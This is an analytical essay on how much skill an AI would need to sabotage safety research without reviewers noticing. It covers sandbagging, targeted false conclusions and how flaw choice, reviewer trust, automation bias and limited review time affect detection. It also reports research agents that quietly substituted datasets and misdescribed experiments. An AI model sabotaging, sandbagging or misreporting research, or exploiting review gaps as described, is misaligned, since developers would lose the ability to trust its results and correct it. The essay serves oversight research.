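# How much skill an AI needs to sabotage research without being caught

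## The question and its terms

Research sabotage by AI means an AI system deliberately making research slower, worse or false while appearing to do it properly. Writers on AI safety worry about it because the companies that build advanced AI already give much of their own research to AI systems, including research on whether those systems are safe. It is not yet known how much skill such sabotage would take. If an AI must be about as good as the researchers it works for before it can mislead them, the danger arrives at roughly the time when it could replace them. The danger arrives earlier if much less skill is enough, while people still do a good part of the work and believe they are in charge of it.

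### Why developers give research to AI

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses existing Claude models to help build the next ones. They generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents on the company's computers and assess whether newly trained models behave as intended. The company's reason is that its safety research goes better with the models than without them, if they are reliable. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI tries to measure how far coding agents speed up its own research and where they fall short. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Some researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on them. OpenAI still calls humans central to the work.

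Speed is another reason, and may become the main one. The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer roughly estimates that six months of work at ten times human speed equals five years of research. If AI improves quickly, a developer may have only months to make the next system safe, and human researchers alone would make little progress in that time.

Safety research is also where spoiled work could do unusual damage. If an AI does a poor job of speeding up a program, somebody notices that the program is still slow. A safety study, however, ends in a judgement, for instance that a model is honest, and developers act on it by releasing the model or giving it more access. If the judgement is wrong, there may be no visible failure until the one the study was supposed to prevent. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that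 tests advanced models, explains that it studies the problem because misbehaviour in safety work could leave future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. The line between safety research and other work is not clear, though. The blogger thezvi (2026) objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that changing other parts of a company's training process can do as much harm as altering safety results, or more.

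### What counts as sabotage

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sabotage broadly as an AI model with powerful access inside an organisation using that access, on its own, to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. Its example is altering the results of safety research, "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals", so an honest mistake can count if the stakes are high enough. Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) narrowed the threat to exclude honest mistakes, but it still includes harm that a model causes as a side effect of other misconduct.

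The narrow reading of sabotage, which requires it to be deliberate, is more useful for a question about skill because making mistakes takes no skill. Here, "deliberately" means only that the system could have done the work better, and that it fell short because of what it was aiming at, not because it lacked ability. Deliberately performing below one's ability is called sandbagging. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) add a condition about the outcome. They count deliberate actions that would lead an experiment to a wrong main result, and exclude reasonable errors that would not change it.

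An AI's ability to sabotage research without being caught is distinct from its willingness to do so, but ability may affect willingness. UK AISI found in 2026 that none of the four Claude models it tested sabotaged safety research unprompted, though all four could tell the tests from real use when asked. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) warn in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier round of the same work, that a model might sabotage research only when it was highly confident of not being caught. Such a model might behave well only because it was not yet skilled enough to be confident.

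### An example: does the training method work?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest, and that the method actually has no effect. An AI assistant trains two copies of the model, one with the method and one without, asks both the same questions, counts the honest answers and writes a report. This would take a human researcher two weeks. A careful reviewer then gets three hours with the report, the code and the data. A careful reviewer here is a competent researcher who sets out to find faults and has hours, not minutes, to do so. If the report passes this review, the developer will use the method on its next model.

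The assistant could be slow and mediocre throughout, so that a two-week project takes eight weeks and gives an answer too unclear to use. Or it could do nearly everything well but deliver a report that falsely concludes the method works. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on its model Claude Opus 4 similarly distinguishes frequent poor performance that looks ordinary from a small number of well-chosen actions. The report covers nine ways sabotage might contribute to a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists all nine in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Diffuse sandbagging on safety research is first and targeted sabotage of safety research is second, followed by others such as leaks and poisoned training data.

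In its February report, Anthropic rates diffuse sandbagging as high in frequency and low in complexity. Each act is simple, but the model would have to carry out a great many of them without doing visibly worse on safety work than its record elsewhere would lead people to expect. Anthropic rates targeted sabotage as low in frequency and high in complexity. It tries not to rely much on any one experiment, and it tests a finding more the more it relies on it, so a few bad actions would have to occur where they mattered and where nobody was likely to look. These ratings are reasoned estimates based on how one company works, not measurements.

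Anthropic sorts sabotage mainly by the number of acts. When the subject is skill, sorting by aim is more helpful. "Targeted sabotage" here means sabotage meant to produce a particular false conclusion, as opposed to general slowness or poor quality. If sabotage delays an honesty study by six weeks but the study still reaches the right answer, the developer loses time, perhaps time it could not spare, but no one is misled.

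Suppose the assistant has chosen to aim for the false conclusion. If the reviewer passes the report and the developer trains its next model with the method, the flaw counts as undetected, even if someone finds it a year later, because people relied on the result before then. If the reviewer instead finds and corrects the flaw but takes it for an honest mistake, the flaw is detected but unattributed. The developer doesn't adopt a useless method, but it keeps using the assistant as before and has no reason to recheck the assistant's other work. Avoiding attribution is probably easier than avoiding detection, because the flaw only has to resemble something an honest researcher might have done.

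Reviewers also have good reason to assume honesty. How suspicious they should be depends on the base rate, the share of all work that is sabotaged. If one study in 100 were sabotaged, and reviewers flagged 80 per cent of sabotaged studies and 10 per cent of honest ones, then out of 1,000 studies they would flag 8 correctly and 99 wrongly. Fewer than 8 per cent of the flags would be correct, and a reviewer who knew this would attribute most faults to error.

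### The skill threshold

The skill threshold is the least skill an AI needs for its sabotage to change what people conclude and usually pass a given review. Both conditions are necessary because nonsense doesn't change what people conclude, and a subtle fault that passes review achieves nothing if it leaves the conclusion unchanged.

No single number will do for the threshold, because it depends on the review. Write r for the reviewer's skill, t for the time the reviewer has, and k for the kind of research. Let p(s; r, t, k) be the chance that an attempt by a saboteur of skill s changes the conclusion and passes the review. If "usually" means more often than not, then the threshold is

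T(r, t, k) = the smallest s for which p(s; r, t, k) > 1/2.

In the honesty study, r is the skill of a competent researcher, t is three hours, and k is an experiment that compares two trained models. Other things equal, a better reviewer or a longer review should raise T or leave it unchanged. T may be much lower if the reviewer has only ten minutes, and very high if the reviewer has a month and the means to run the whole study again. For some kinds of research, there may be no s that is enough, because a computer that checks a proof line by line rejects a false step however clever its author is. When researchers have no agreed way of checking an answer, T may be low however able the reviewer is.

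We compare T(r, t, k) with D(k), the skill it takes to do that kind of research well. The question is whether T is close to D(k), so that undetected sabotage takes about as much skill as research, or far below it. The answer can change from one review to the next, so someone who says T is low when reviewers are in a hurry does not contradict someone who says it is high when they are careful, though they may think they disagree.

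"Usually" also leaves open how many attempts are being counted. If reviews are independent, a saboteur that has a 90 per cent chance of passing each one has only about a 35 per cent chance of passing ten in a row (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Anthropic reasons similarly when it expects that catching even a low percentage of targeted attempts would probably be enough to prevent catastrophe, since the first catch would prompt a search for the others. But this works only if someone recognises the flaw as sabotage, because a flaw that looks like a mistake would not prompt a search.

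Measuring T directly would require many known cases of sabotage by systems of known skill, and few exist. One substitute is the planted-error trial, in which researchers put known errors into a paper and count how many the reviewers find. This gives a fair idea of what a given reviewer misses in a given time. It is much less informative about s, because it doesn't measure how much skill it takes to produce an error that changes the conclusion and looks natural in context.

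### What "comparable skill" could mean

The single number s used so far is a simplification, because skill at research has several parts and a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

"Comparable skill" might mean that a saboteur has to know everything the researcher needs to know to do the honesty study well, including how models learn, what should count as an honest answer and how large a difference chance alone could produce. It might also mean comparable reliability. If the study has twenty steps and every one must be right, a researcher who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time produces a sound study 82 per cent of the time, while one who manages 95 per cent does so only 36 per cent of the time. An AI could therefore know everything the researcher knows and still fall well short of D because it is less consistent. Whether it would also fall short of T depends on how a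 slip affects the sabotage. The reviewer might take the slip for another ordinary error, or it might lead the reviewer to the sabotage.

A third measure is the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, which METR estimates in human working time. By that measure, the honesty study is a two-week task. Sabotaging it is also a two-week task if the AI must complete the whole study with one thing wrong, but it may be an hour's work if people do most of the study and the AI supplies one part.

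The same system can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. OpenAI's agents scored 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, so they can do work of that length, but not yet dependably. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, and METR replied in its review that the claim would be clearer if Anthropic specified how complex, perhaps as a length of task. Reliability at a given length may also depend on spending. METR thought it plausible that Opus 4 could do many hour-long software tasks reliably if someone paid for an elaborate set-up around it, such as a vote among a thousand attempts.

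### Before AI can replace researchers

Pre-automation AI is AI that does a good part of research work but cannot yet replace human researchers. Clymer describes the end of this stage. His goal is to safely replace human safety researchers with AI agents, making the humans, in his word, "obsolete". For a safe handover, he requires the agents to be more trustworthy than the people they replace and more capable in every way relevant to the task. He expects human influence to shrink gradually, so a company may have handed over in practice while its staff still formally approve the agents' work. In his illustration, agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks every day. A person checking them over an eight-hour shift would have just under three seconds for each.

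If T is close to D, an AI becomes able to sabotage research at about the time it becomes able to take the research over, and by then a developer who follows Clymer's second condition will be examining its trustworthiness anyway. If T is well below D, the AI can for a time spoil research that it could not do properly itself. Developers will not yet have tested it for a handover, because they will not yet be considering one. During that time it will also help with studies that developers later use to decide whether a handover is safe, and the honesty study could easily be one of them.

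Anthropic describes two cases on either side of this stretch. It considers serious harm from sabotage very unlikely when models cannot reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people are heavily involved in reviewing their work. Such harm becomes highly plausible, in its view, when models routinely do significant technical work with very little human oversight, as senior staff would. Pre-automation AI falls in between, since it can do hours of work but is subject to review that catches some problems.

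Developers who want to show that such a system is safe can use an inability argument, which holds that the system lacks the skill to do the harm, whatever its aims. Anthropic seldom rests a whole safety case on this argument, and more often uses a model's limits to support another safeguard, for example as grounds for trusting that a simple monitor would catch bad behaviour. A low skill threshold for undetected sabotage would weaken both uses of the argument, even while the model still looked like a rather clumsy assistant.

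## The view that spoiling research is easier than doing it

Breaking something is generally easier than making it. If that is true of research, then the minimum skill needed to sabotage research undetected (T) is well below the skill needed to do it properly (D). An AI could then mislead its developers well before it was skilled enough to replace them.

Writers on AI safety often assert some part of this view, but none seems to argue for all of it, so the argument here is a reconstruction. Anthropic, for example, rates diffuse sandbagging as low in complexity. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that gradually handing alignment research over to AI agents could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases" even if no agent is trying to sabotage anything. (Alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and a safety case is a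 structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.) If agents can mislead people by accident, it is natural to think they could do so on purpose without much more skill. Redwood Research's *research sabotage in ml codebases* leaves the matter open, saying that how much to worry "depends substantially on how hard it is" to sabotage research in ways reviewers miss.

### The argument and its premises

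Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. A study can go wrong in many ways and right in only a few.
2. One flaw can be enough to make its conclusion false.
3. A reviewer has to check everything, whereas a saboteur has to spoil only one thing.
4. Honest mistakes are common, so a flaw does not look like malice even when somebody finds it.

If all of them hold, the saboteur seems to have an easier job than either the researcher or the reviewer, and T should be well below D.

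A study can go wrong in more ways than it can go right, but that alone does not make sabotage easy. In the honesty study, an AI assistant tests whether a training method makes a model more honest. If the study has twenty steps and the assistant could get each one wrong in fifty ways, there are 1,000 possible flaws before counting combinations. Most of these may be useless to a saboteur, just as most badly printed banknotes would not fool a shopkeeper. The difficulty of sabotage depends on what share of the flaws would work and how hard it is to find one that does.

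Whether one flaw is enough to spoil a study depends on the study's design. The honesty study draws its conclusion from a single comparison between two models, so a wrong count of honest answers could reverse it. If the developer also ran a second test with different questions, a flaw in one test would make the two results disagree, and somebody would ask why. Anthropic's habit of not relying much on any one result also makes a single flaw less likely to be enough.

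*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on the opposite of the one-flaw premise. It outlines how a developer might argue that an AI research agent is safe when a second model, trained on debates, checks the agent's papers. One step in the argument is that effective sabotage "would require a certain number of bad actions", Z. A larger Z makes sabotage harder because the agent has to avoid detection more times. The sketch lists two ways this step could fail. The agent might become more capable during use and find more harmful actions, so that it needs fewer of them, or it might mislead people gradually with statements that are never quite false.

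In Shenoy and colleagues' trial, even though an expert researcher planted the flaws, 16 of the 33 were minor, meaning that nobody had to correct them to recover the right headline conclusion. The premise is therefore true of some flaws in some studies, which is all that "can" means. But the argument works only if the saboteur also knows which flaws those are.

A reviewer needs to check everything only if they want certainty. With three hours for twenty steps, a reviewer has nine minutes for each. If only four steps could reverse the conclusion, and the reviewer knows which, they have 45 minutes for each. The reviewer can also check the answer without checking the steps, by repeating the experiment with fresh code. If the answers differ, something is wrong, even if the reviewer doesn't know where. The saboteur's advantage is greatest when repeating the work would take too much time or money,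 or when nobody is sure which steps matter.

The same premise may also understate how hard the saboteur's task is. Spoiling research is easy only when someone else has done the rest of the work. An assistant that carries out the whole honesty study has to spoil only one of its twenty steps, but the other nineteen still have to look competent, or the reviewer will distrust the report before reaching the spoiled one.

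Honest mistakes are common, but this mainly helps a saboteur hide that a flaw was deliberate, since a flaw that the reviewer corrects misleads nobody. It matters more when the sabotage consists of generally slow or poor work, because there may be no single flaw to correct. Anthropic says its research areas differ so much in difficulty that it is not confident it could detect sandbagging by comparing a model's performance across them. In February, however, it thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time a given experiment takes, because people take part in every critical stage of its safety research. It also expected this protection to weaken as it automated more of the work.

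### A thousand possible flaws

The main objection to the argument is that most flaws either leave the conclusion unchanged or are easy to spot. Suppose, for illustration, that the honesty study has 1,000 possible flaws, of which 700 change nothing important, 250 would change the conclusion but are obvious to a careful reviewer, and 50 are both harmful and hard to see. A saboteur that chose among them at random would succeed 5 per cent of the time, far short of the skill threshold, which requires success more often than not.

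The dispute is therefore over how much skill it takes to choose a better flaw. Suppose the AI understands the study well enough to rule out the 700 harmless flaws but has no idea what a reviewer would notice. It picks from the remaining 300 and succeeds about 17 per cent of the time. If it instead knows what a reviewer would notice but not what the conclusion depends on, it rules out the 250 obvious flaws, picks from the remaining 750 and succeeds less than 7 per cent of the time. On these figures, knowing which flaws affect the conclusion is more useful than knowing which ones a reviewer would notice, but neither is enough alone.

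An AI with some of both kinds of knowledge would still have to be quite accurate. There are 950 unsuitable flaws and only 50 suitable ones, so to succeed more than half the time, the AI must be more than 19 times as likely to approve a suitable flaw as an unsuitable one. If it approves 40 of the suitable flaws, for example, it must approve fewer than 40 of the unsuitable ones (about 4 per cent).

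Someone who thinks that sabotaging research undetected takes nearly as much skill as doing it can say that choosing a harmful flaw no one will notice requires a researcher's judgement. The saboteur has to understand the study about as well as the person who designed it to know which flaws would change the answer and which of those a colleague would spot. The flaw must also push the result in the intended direction, which may require knowing the true result.

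A good reply is that the AI needs only one flaw, so it does not have to sort all 1,000. A student who could not mark a whole exam may still be certain of the answer to one question, and an AI with patchy knowledge may likewise be right about one of the 50. But the AI also has to know which of its confident judgements to trust, and patchy knowledge often comes with misplaced confidence. How much skill that takes is an empirical question that we cannot settle with invented figures.

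An unskilled saboteur might make up for bad choices with many attempts. If the AI put one random flaw into each of 14 similar studies, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of misleading people in at least one. It would also have about a 98 per cent chance of committing at least one obvious flaw, and would commit three or four on average. Because honest mistakes are common, reviewers may put those flaws down to error and let the AI carry on. But the AI cannot choose which study it spoils. If the developer's decision about its next model rests on the honesty study, the chance of a false conclusion there is still 5 per cent.

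The proportions also depend on how thorough the review is. Suppose the reviewer has ten minutes instead of three hours, and in that time would notice only 50 of the 250 flaws that a careful reviewer finds obvious. The other 200 would then work, as well as the 50 that already did, for a total of 250. A random choice would succeed 25 per cent of the time, and an AI that can only rule out the harmless flaws would succeed 83 per cent of the time. With the same skill, that AI would be well over the threshold for the short review and well under it for the long one. The argument therefore depends as much on how many errors real reviewers miss as on how many ways there are to make one.

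### AI agents that broke research norms

AI systems already produce misleading research without intent to sabotage it. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Given a research task in machine learning, these systems can plan the experiments, write and run the code, and write a finished paper without human help. The researchers invented a new task so that the underlying models could not have seen the answers in training. In this task, a program must learn a hidden rule that accepts some sequences of coloured shapes and rejects others. The researchers then looked for four kinds of bad practice.

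One problem was that the systems chose convenient tests. The researchers gave each system a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, with meaningless names, and asked it to choose four. Agent Laboratory chose the first four in 82 per cent of the 945 runs in which it chose any, whatever order the datasets were listed in. The AI Scientist instead favoured easy datasets when it could see the best previous score on each. They made up 47 per cent of its choices, compared with 18 per cent when it saw only the names.

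To check whether the systems looked at the test answers in advance, Luo and colleagues made 20 or 30 per cent of those answers wrong. A method developed without seeing them should then score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent, so a higher score would be suspicious. Neither system cheated in this way in its 20 runs. But two of Agent Laboratory's runs and five of The AI Scientist's used a cut-down or made-up dataset instead of the one supplied. The papers from both of those Agent Laboratory runs, and from some of The AI Scientist's, did not disclose this.

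In a third test, the researchers gave each system two equally good measures of success, which they had arranged to disagree. Neither system seemed to pick the more flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, while The AI Scientist used neither measure and reported something else in 30 to 60 per cent of runs, depending on the set-up.

The clearest failure was in how the systems chose which experiment to report. A researcher should choose between methods using the training and validation data, and use the test data only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system five candidate experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose that candidate when the scores were in their original order, but chose it in 49 per cent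 of 200 trials after the reversal. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. A person who knowingly chose this way would be cherry-picking, but these systems did it because their software shows the test scores to the component that picks the winner.

Luo and colleagues tested whether an AI reviewer, rather than a human author, would miss such flaws. They gave a language model a set of projects, half of which contained flaws, including some that the researchers had inserted by hand. When the model saw only the finished paper, it judged 51 per cent of cases correctly, which is no better than guessing. When it also saw the logs and code, it judged 74 per cent correctly, but still wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects.

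There is less evidence about people. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports a conference talk in May 2026 in which Shah said that the problems took "a lot of sleuthing" to find and that a human author could easily miss them. He also said that the agents fabricated results when experiments went badly. That claim is stronger than the paper, which found no deliberate misuse of measures and, citing the logs, explains one of the made-up datasets as a way to work faster. Samuel Schmidgall, who helped to develop Agent Laboratory, said the core findings were worth taking seriously but pointed out that such systems come with warnings that people should oversee every stage.

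A careful reviewer would probably have caught some of the flaws. Four of The AI Scientist's runs with substituted data scored 97 per cent or more when the reference score was 70 or 80, which a competent reviewer would question. Agent Laboratory's two such runs scored 66 and 71 per cent against a reference of 70, which would not raise suspicion.

These systems were not good researchers. The AI Scientist wrote its code with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from early 2025, and in seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs on the partly wrong answers, its method scored below 54 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Yet both systems produced ordinary-looking papers that misdescribed their experiments. Evidently, it takes little skill to do research that is wrong in ways that are hard to notice. But that alone does not put these systems over the skill threshold, because only 7 of the 40 runs substituted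 the data, and the tests did not measure whether either system could have picked the shortcut that led to a conclusion it wanted.

### The Michigan cell cultures

Evidence about deliberate sabotage has to come from human cases. Scientific American's *Lab Sabotage* reports that Heather Ames, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, began to suspect in 2009 that someone was tampering with her experiments. According to The Scientist's *Two counts of misconduct*, she kept making what looked like the same mistakes, and when she corrected them, new ones appeared. Her suspicion grew when the experiments worked in another laboratory.

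On 28 February 2010 Ames told the head of her laboratory, Theodora Ross, that she suspected sabotage, and showed her a flask of culture medium that reeked of alcohol. In an account for a US advisory board on biosecurity, Ross (2011) recalls consulting ten professors that day. They told her to relax, saying that experiments often fail, that people want an excuse, and that Ames was probably doing it to herself. Ross came to suspect Ames too, because the method seemed "just too obvious" for a real saboteur. University officials agreed that Ames was a likely culprit and had Ross send her to a therapist. A police detective also suspected Ames and gave her a lie detector test, which she passed.

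Then they put cameras in the laboratory. Scientific American reports that within about a day these caught Vipul Bhrigu, a postdoctoral researcher who, according to Ross, was the only member of the laboratory nobody had suspected. It was 22 April, 53 days after Ames first went to Ross and some months after she became suspicious. The US Office of Research Integrity found that Bhrigu had tampered with five experiments, switched the labels on four dishes of cells and added alcohol to Ames's cultures (*Findings of Research Misconduct*, Federal Register, 2011). The deception lasted several months, and he admitted it only after the police told him they had him on video.

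Bhrigu had a doctorate, but he hardly needed it to put alcohol in a flask. He did need access to the laboratory and the goodwill of the people in it. He also didn't have to produce a convincing study himself, because Ames was doing the research and he only had to spoil it. An AI that supplies one part of a human project is closer to his position than an AI that carries out a study alone.

His aim made the sabotage even easier. Discover's *The Peculiar Case of a Postdoc Sabotaging His Colleague's Cell Cultures* reports that he had hoped to slow Ames down. The Office found that his acts put false results into the research record, but he does not seem to have wanted any particular result, so almost any failure would do. A flaw too obvious to support a false conclusion can still set a student back a week. Of the 1,000 flaws in the example, he could have used the 250 obvious ones as well as the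 50 hidden ones.

Ames could also see that her experiments were failing, but it took months to establish that somebody was making them fail. The case is therefore good evidence that people readily blame sabotage on error or stress, and that a crude method can even protect the culprit, because colleagues expect a real saboteur to be cleverer, but it is poor evidence that a crude method could lead a careful reviewer to accept a false conclusion of the saboteur's choosing. The case is also on record only because someone caught Bhrigu. Since saboteurs who are never caught are missing from the record, the known cases probably make sabotage look clumsier than it is.

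## The view that human trust and limited review time set the bar

Bhrigu's sabotage succeeded for as long as it did because his colleagues trusted him, not because he was skilled at it. The same may be true of AI. On this view, the skill threshold T depends mainly on who checks the work and for how long, and much less on how hard the research is. Even a mediocre system could mislead people who barely check its work, though careful review might catch an excellent one.

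The two cases from Anthropic's February report seem to fit this view, since the company worries far more about models with little oversight than about models under heavy review. But the models with little oversight are also more skilled, so the cases don't show how dangerous a skilled model would be under heavy review, or an unskilled one that nobody checked.

In the report, Anthropic considers the harm at least plausible once models have roughly the abilities of its own research scientists, partly because people would probably let such models do significant technical work with very little oversight. Part of the danger at that level therefore comes from delegation, and that part would arrive sooner if a company in a hurry delegated just as freely to a weaker model.

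The threshold T(r, t, k) assumes a fixed review time t, but t may depend on how good the AI seems. Suppose skill runs from 0 to 100, and T is 80 when reviewers take three hours and 50 when they take twenty minutes. If reviewers always took three hours, the AI would need a skill of 80. If they cut the review to twenty minutes once its skill reached 60, it would pass the threshold at 60 without having learned anything about deception. Most of the experiments relevant to whether people relax in this way come from outside AI research.

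### Famous and unknown authors

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured how much an author's name affects peer review. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Some invitations named only Smith, some only Inoua and some neither. According to *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, 38.5 per cent of researchers accepted the invitation when it named Smith, 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua and 30.7 per cent when it named neither.

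People who agree to review a famous author may already be inclined to like the paper, so Huber and colleagues took the 313 reviewers who had agreed without seeing an author's name and randomly gave each one of three versions of the manuscript. Of these reviewers, 23 per cent recommended rejection when the paper carried only Smith's name, 48 per cent when it was anonymous and 65 per cent when it carried only Inoua's.

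That is a very large difference for the same paper. But the reviewers were judging its merit, and a reviewer who admires the author may still notice a wrong calculation. The experiment is good evidence that reputation affects how reviewers weigh what they see, but weaker evidence that it affects how carefully they look.

Other signs of status seem to matter less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists from six disciplines to rate abstracts, varied the author's country and university, and found little bias. A university's name may be a much weaker signal than a Nobel prize, and an abstract gives a reviewer less to interpret than a whole paper.

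An AI assistant's reputation would be more like Smith's than a university's, because its colleagues would know it from its work. Every copy of a model also shares one reputation, which is an advantage no person has. If a thousand copies had done good studies, reviewers would probably trust the next copy before it had done anything. Journals can reduce the effect of reputation by hiding authors' names, but this would achieve little in a company where reviewers know that AI does most of the work.

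### Deference to automated advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it. Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the share of mammograms judged correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

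Training people about AI does not fully solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did. In half of the trial, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions, and the physicians who received those suggestions did significantly worse.

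People also miss some kinds of error more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to check emissions figures presented as an AI's extractions from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures and the errors by hand. Participants caught 82 per cent of simple slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules, although every screen displayed those rules.

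Participants who viewed AI favourably let more errors through, and this attitude predicted performance better than age or sex did. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, which is evidence against the idea that people relax after seeing a little good work, though three figures are a very short record. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people missed errors more often when automation was always highly accurate than when it was sometimes poor.

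Kahn and colleagues found a smaller effect in their own experiment. They showed aircraft to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and to 702 young members of the public from several countries, who had seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly. Participants then received advice and could change their answers. In the easier rounds, where they could check the advice by eye, members of the public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials, and the cadets did so less often. The public changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst (11.1 per cent) as after advice from an AI (12.1 per cent), so some apparent deference to machines may be deference to advice from any source.

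There is another reason not to apply the larger figures directly to research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task. When experts did the kind of task they do at work, the bias was much weaker or absent. A careful reviewer is more like those experts than like Beck's participants. The radiologists are a troubling exception, though their experiment used a simulated product outside normal practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A developer can change at least the interface and how accountable reviewers are.

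### Why rare flaws are easier to miss

In the earlier example with one sabotaged study in every 100, reviewers flagged 80 per cent of the sabotaged studies. That figure might fall if sabotage were rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) reported that people search much less accurately when targets are rare. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people in that study missed 7 per cent of targets when targets appeared half the time, 16 per cent when they appeared 10 per cent of the time and 30 per cent when they appeared 1 per cent of the time.

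Specialists do the same at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, secretly added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service. They spread the cases over nine months, so cancer remained rare, at about 1 per cent of all mammograms. The service's 14 radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, and at least one found each of the other eight.

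The radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study, so the two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since people should try harder when they believe real patients depend on them. False alarms were also somewhat less common in the clinic (20 per cent, against 27 in the laboratory), as we would expect if people want stronger evidence before reporting something rare, although that difference could be due to chance.

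Reviewing a study differs from searching an image, because a reviewer who looks for any kind of mistake will find one fairly often. At first, then, the rarity of sabotage should mainly affect how reviewers explain the flaws they find, since a reviewer who has never seen sabotage is unlikely to think of it. But if AI assistants become more reliable, honest mistakes will become rare too, and reviewers may begin to miss flaws of every kind, even if they have as much time for each review as before.

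It is unclear how easily developers could prevent this. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses fell readily when people could correct a hasty answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 60 people and blame wandering attention, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and says that many attempted remedies have had little success. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely add known cases to the workload to measure what radiologists miss. A developer could do the same with known flaws in AI-written studies. This would at least show how good its reviews were, and it would give reviewers flaws to find.

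### Review hours against AI output

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer has limited time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of production code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. For the programming tool Claude Code, the share is roughly 90 per cent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that the team says nobody has a complete mental model of the codebase.

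Suppose an engineer used to review ten changes a week and spent an hour on each. If there are now 80 changes and the engineer still has ten hours, each change gets seven and a half minutes. Even if the engineer stops writing code and reviews for a full 40-hour week, each gets only 30 minutes, half the original time. The three-hour review of the honesty study would last about 22 minutes if it shrank by the same factor of eight.

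However, eight times as much code probably does not need eight times as much checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thinks Claude has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The number of findings people rely on has presumably grown much less than the amount of code. If that number had doubled, and only findings needed careful review, each finding would get half as much review time as before, rather than an eighth.

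The gap could become far larger if AI did most of the research. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, imagines 10,000 AI agents that each produce about 1,000 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word). Together they would produce

10⁴ agents × 10³ tokens per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 10¹² tokens a day.

A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 6 × 10⁸ words a week, or roughly 10⁸ a day. The agents would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. Lermen expects this ratio to reach about a million by 2030 if computing power continues to double every seven months and the number of agents grows with it.

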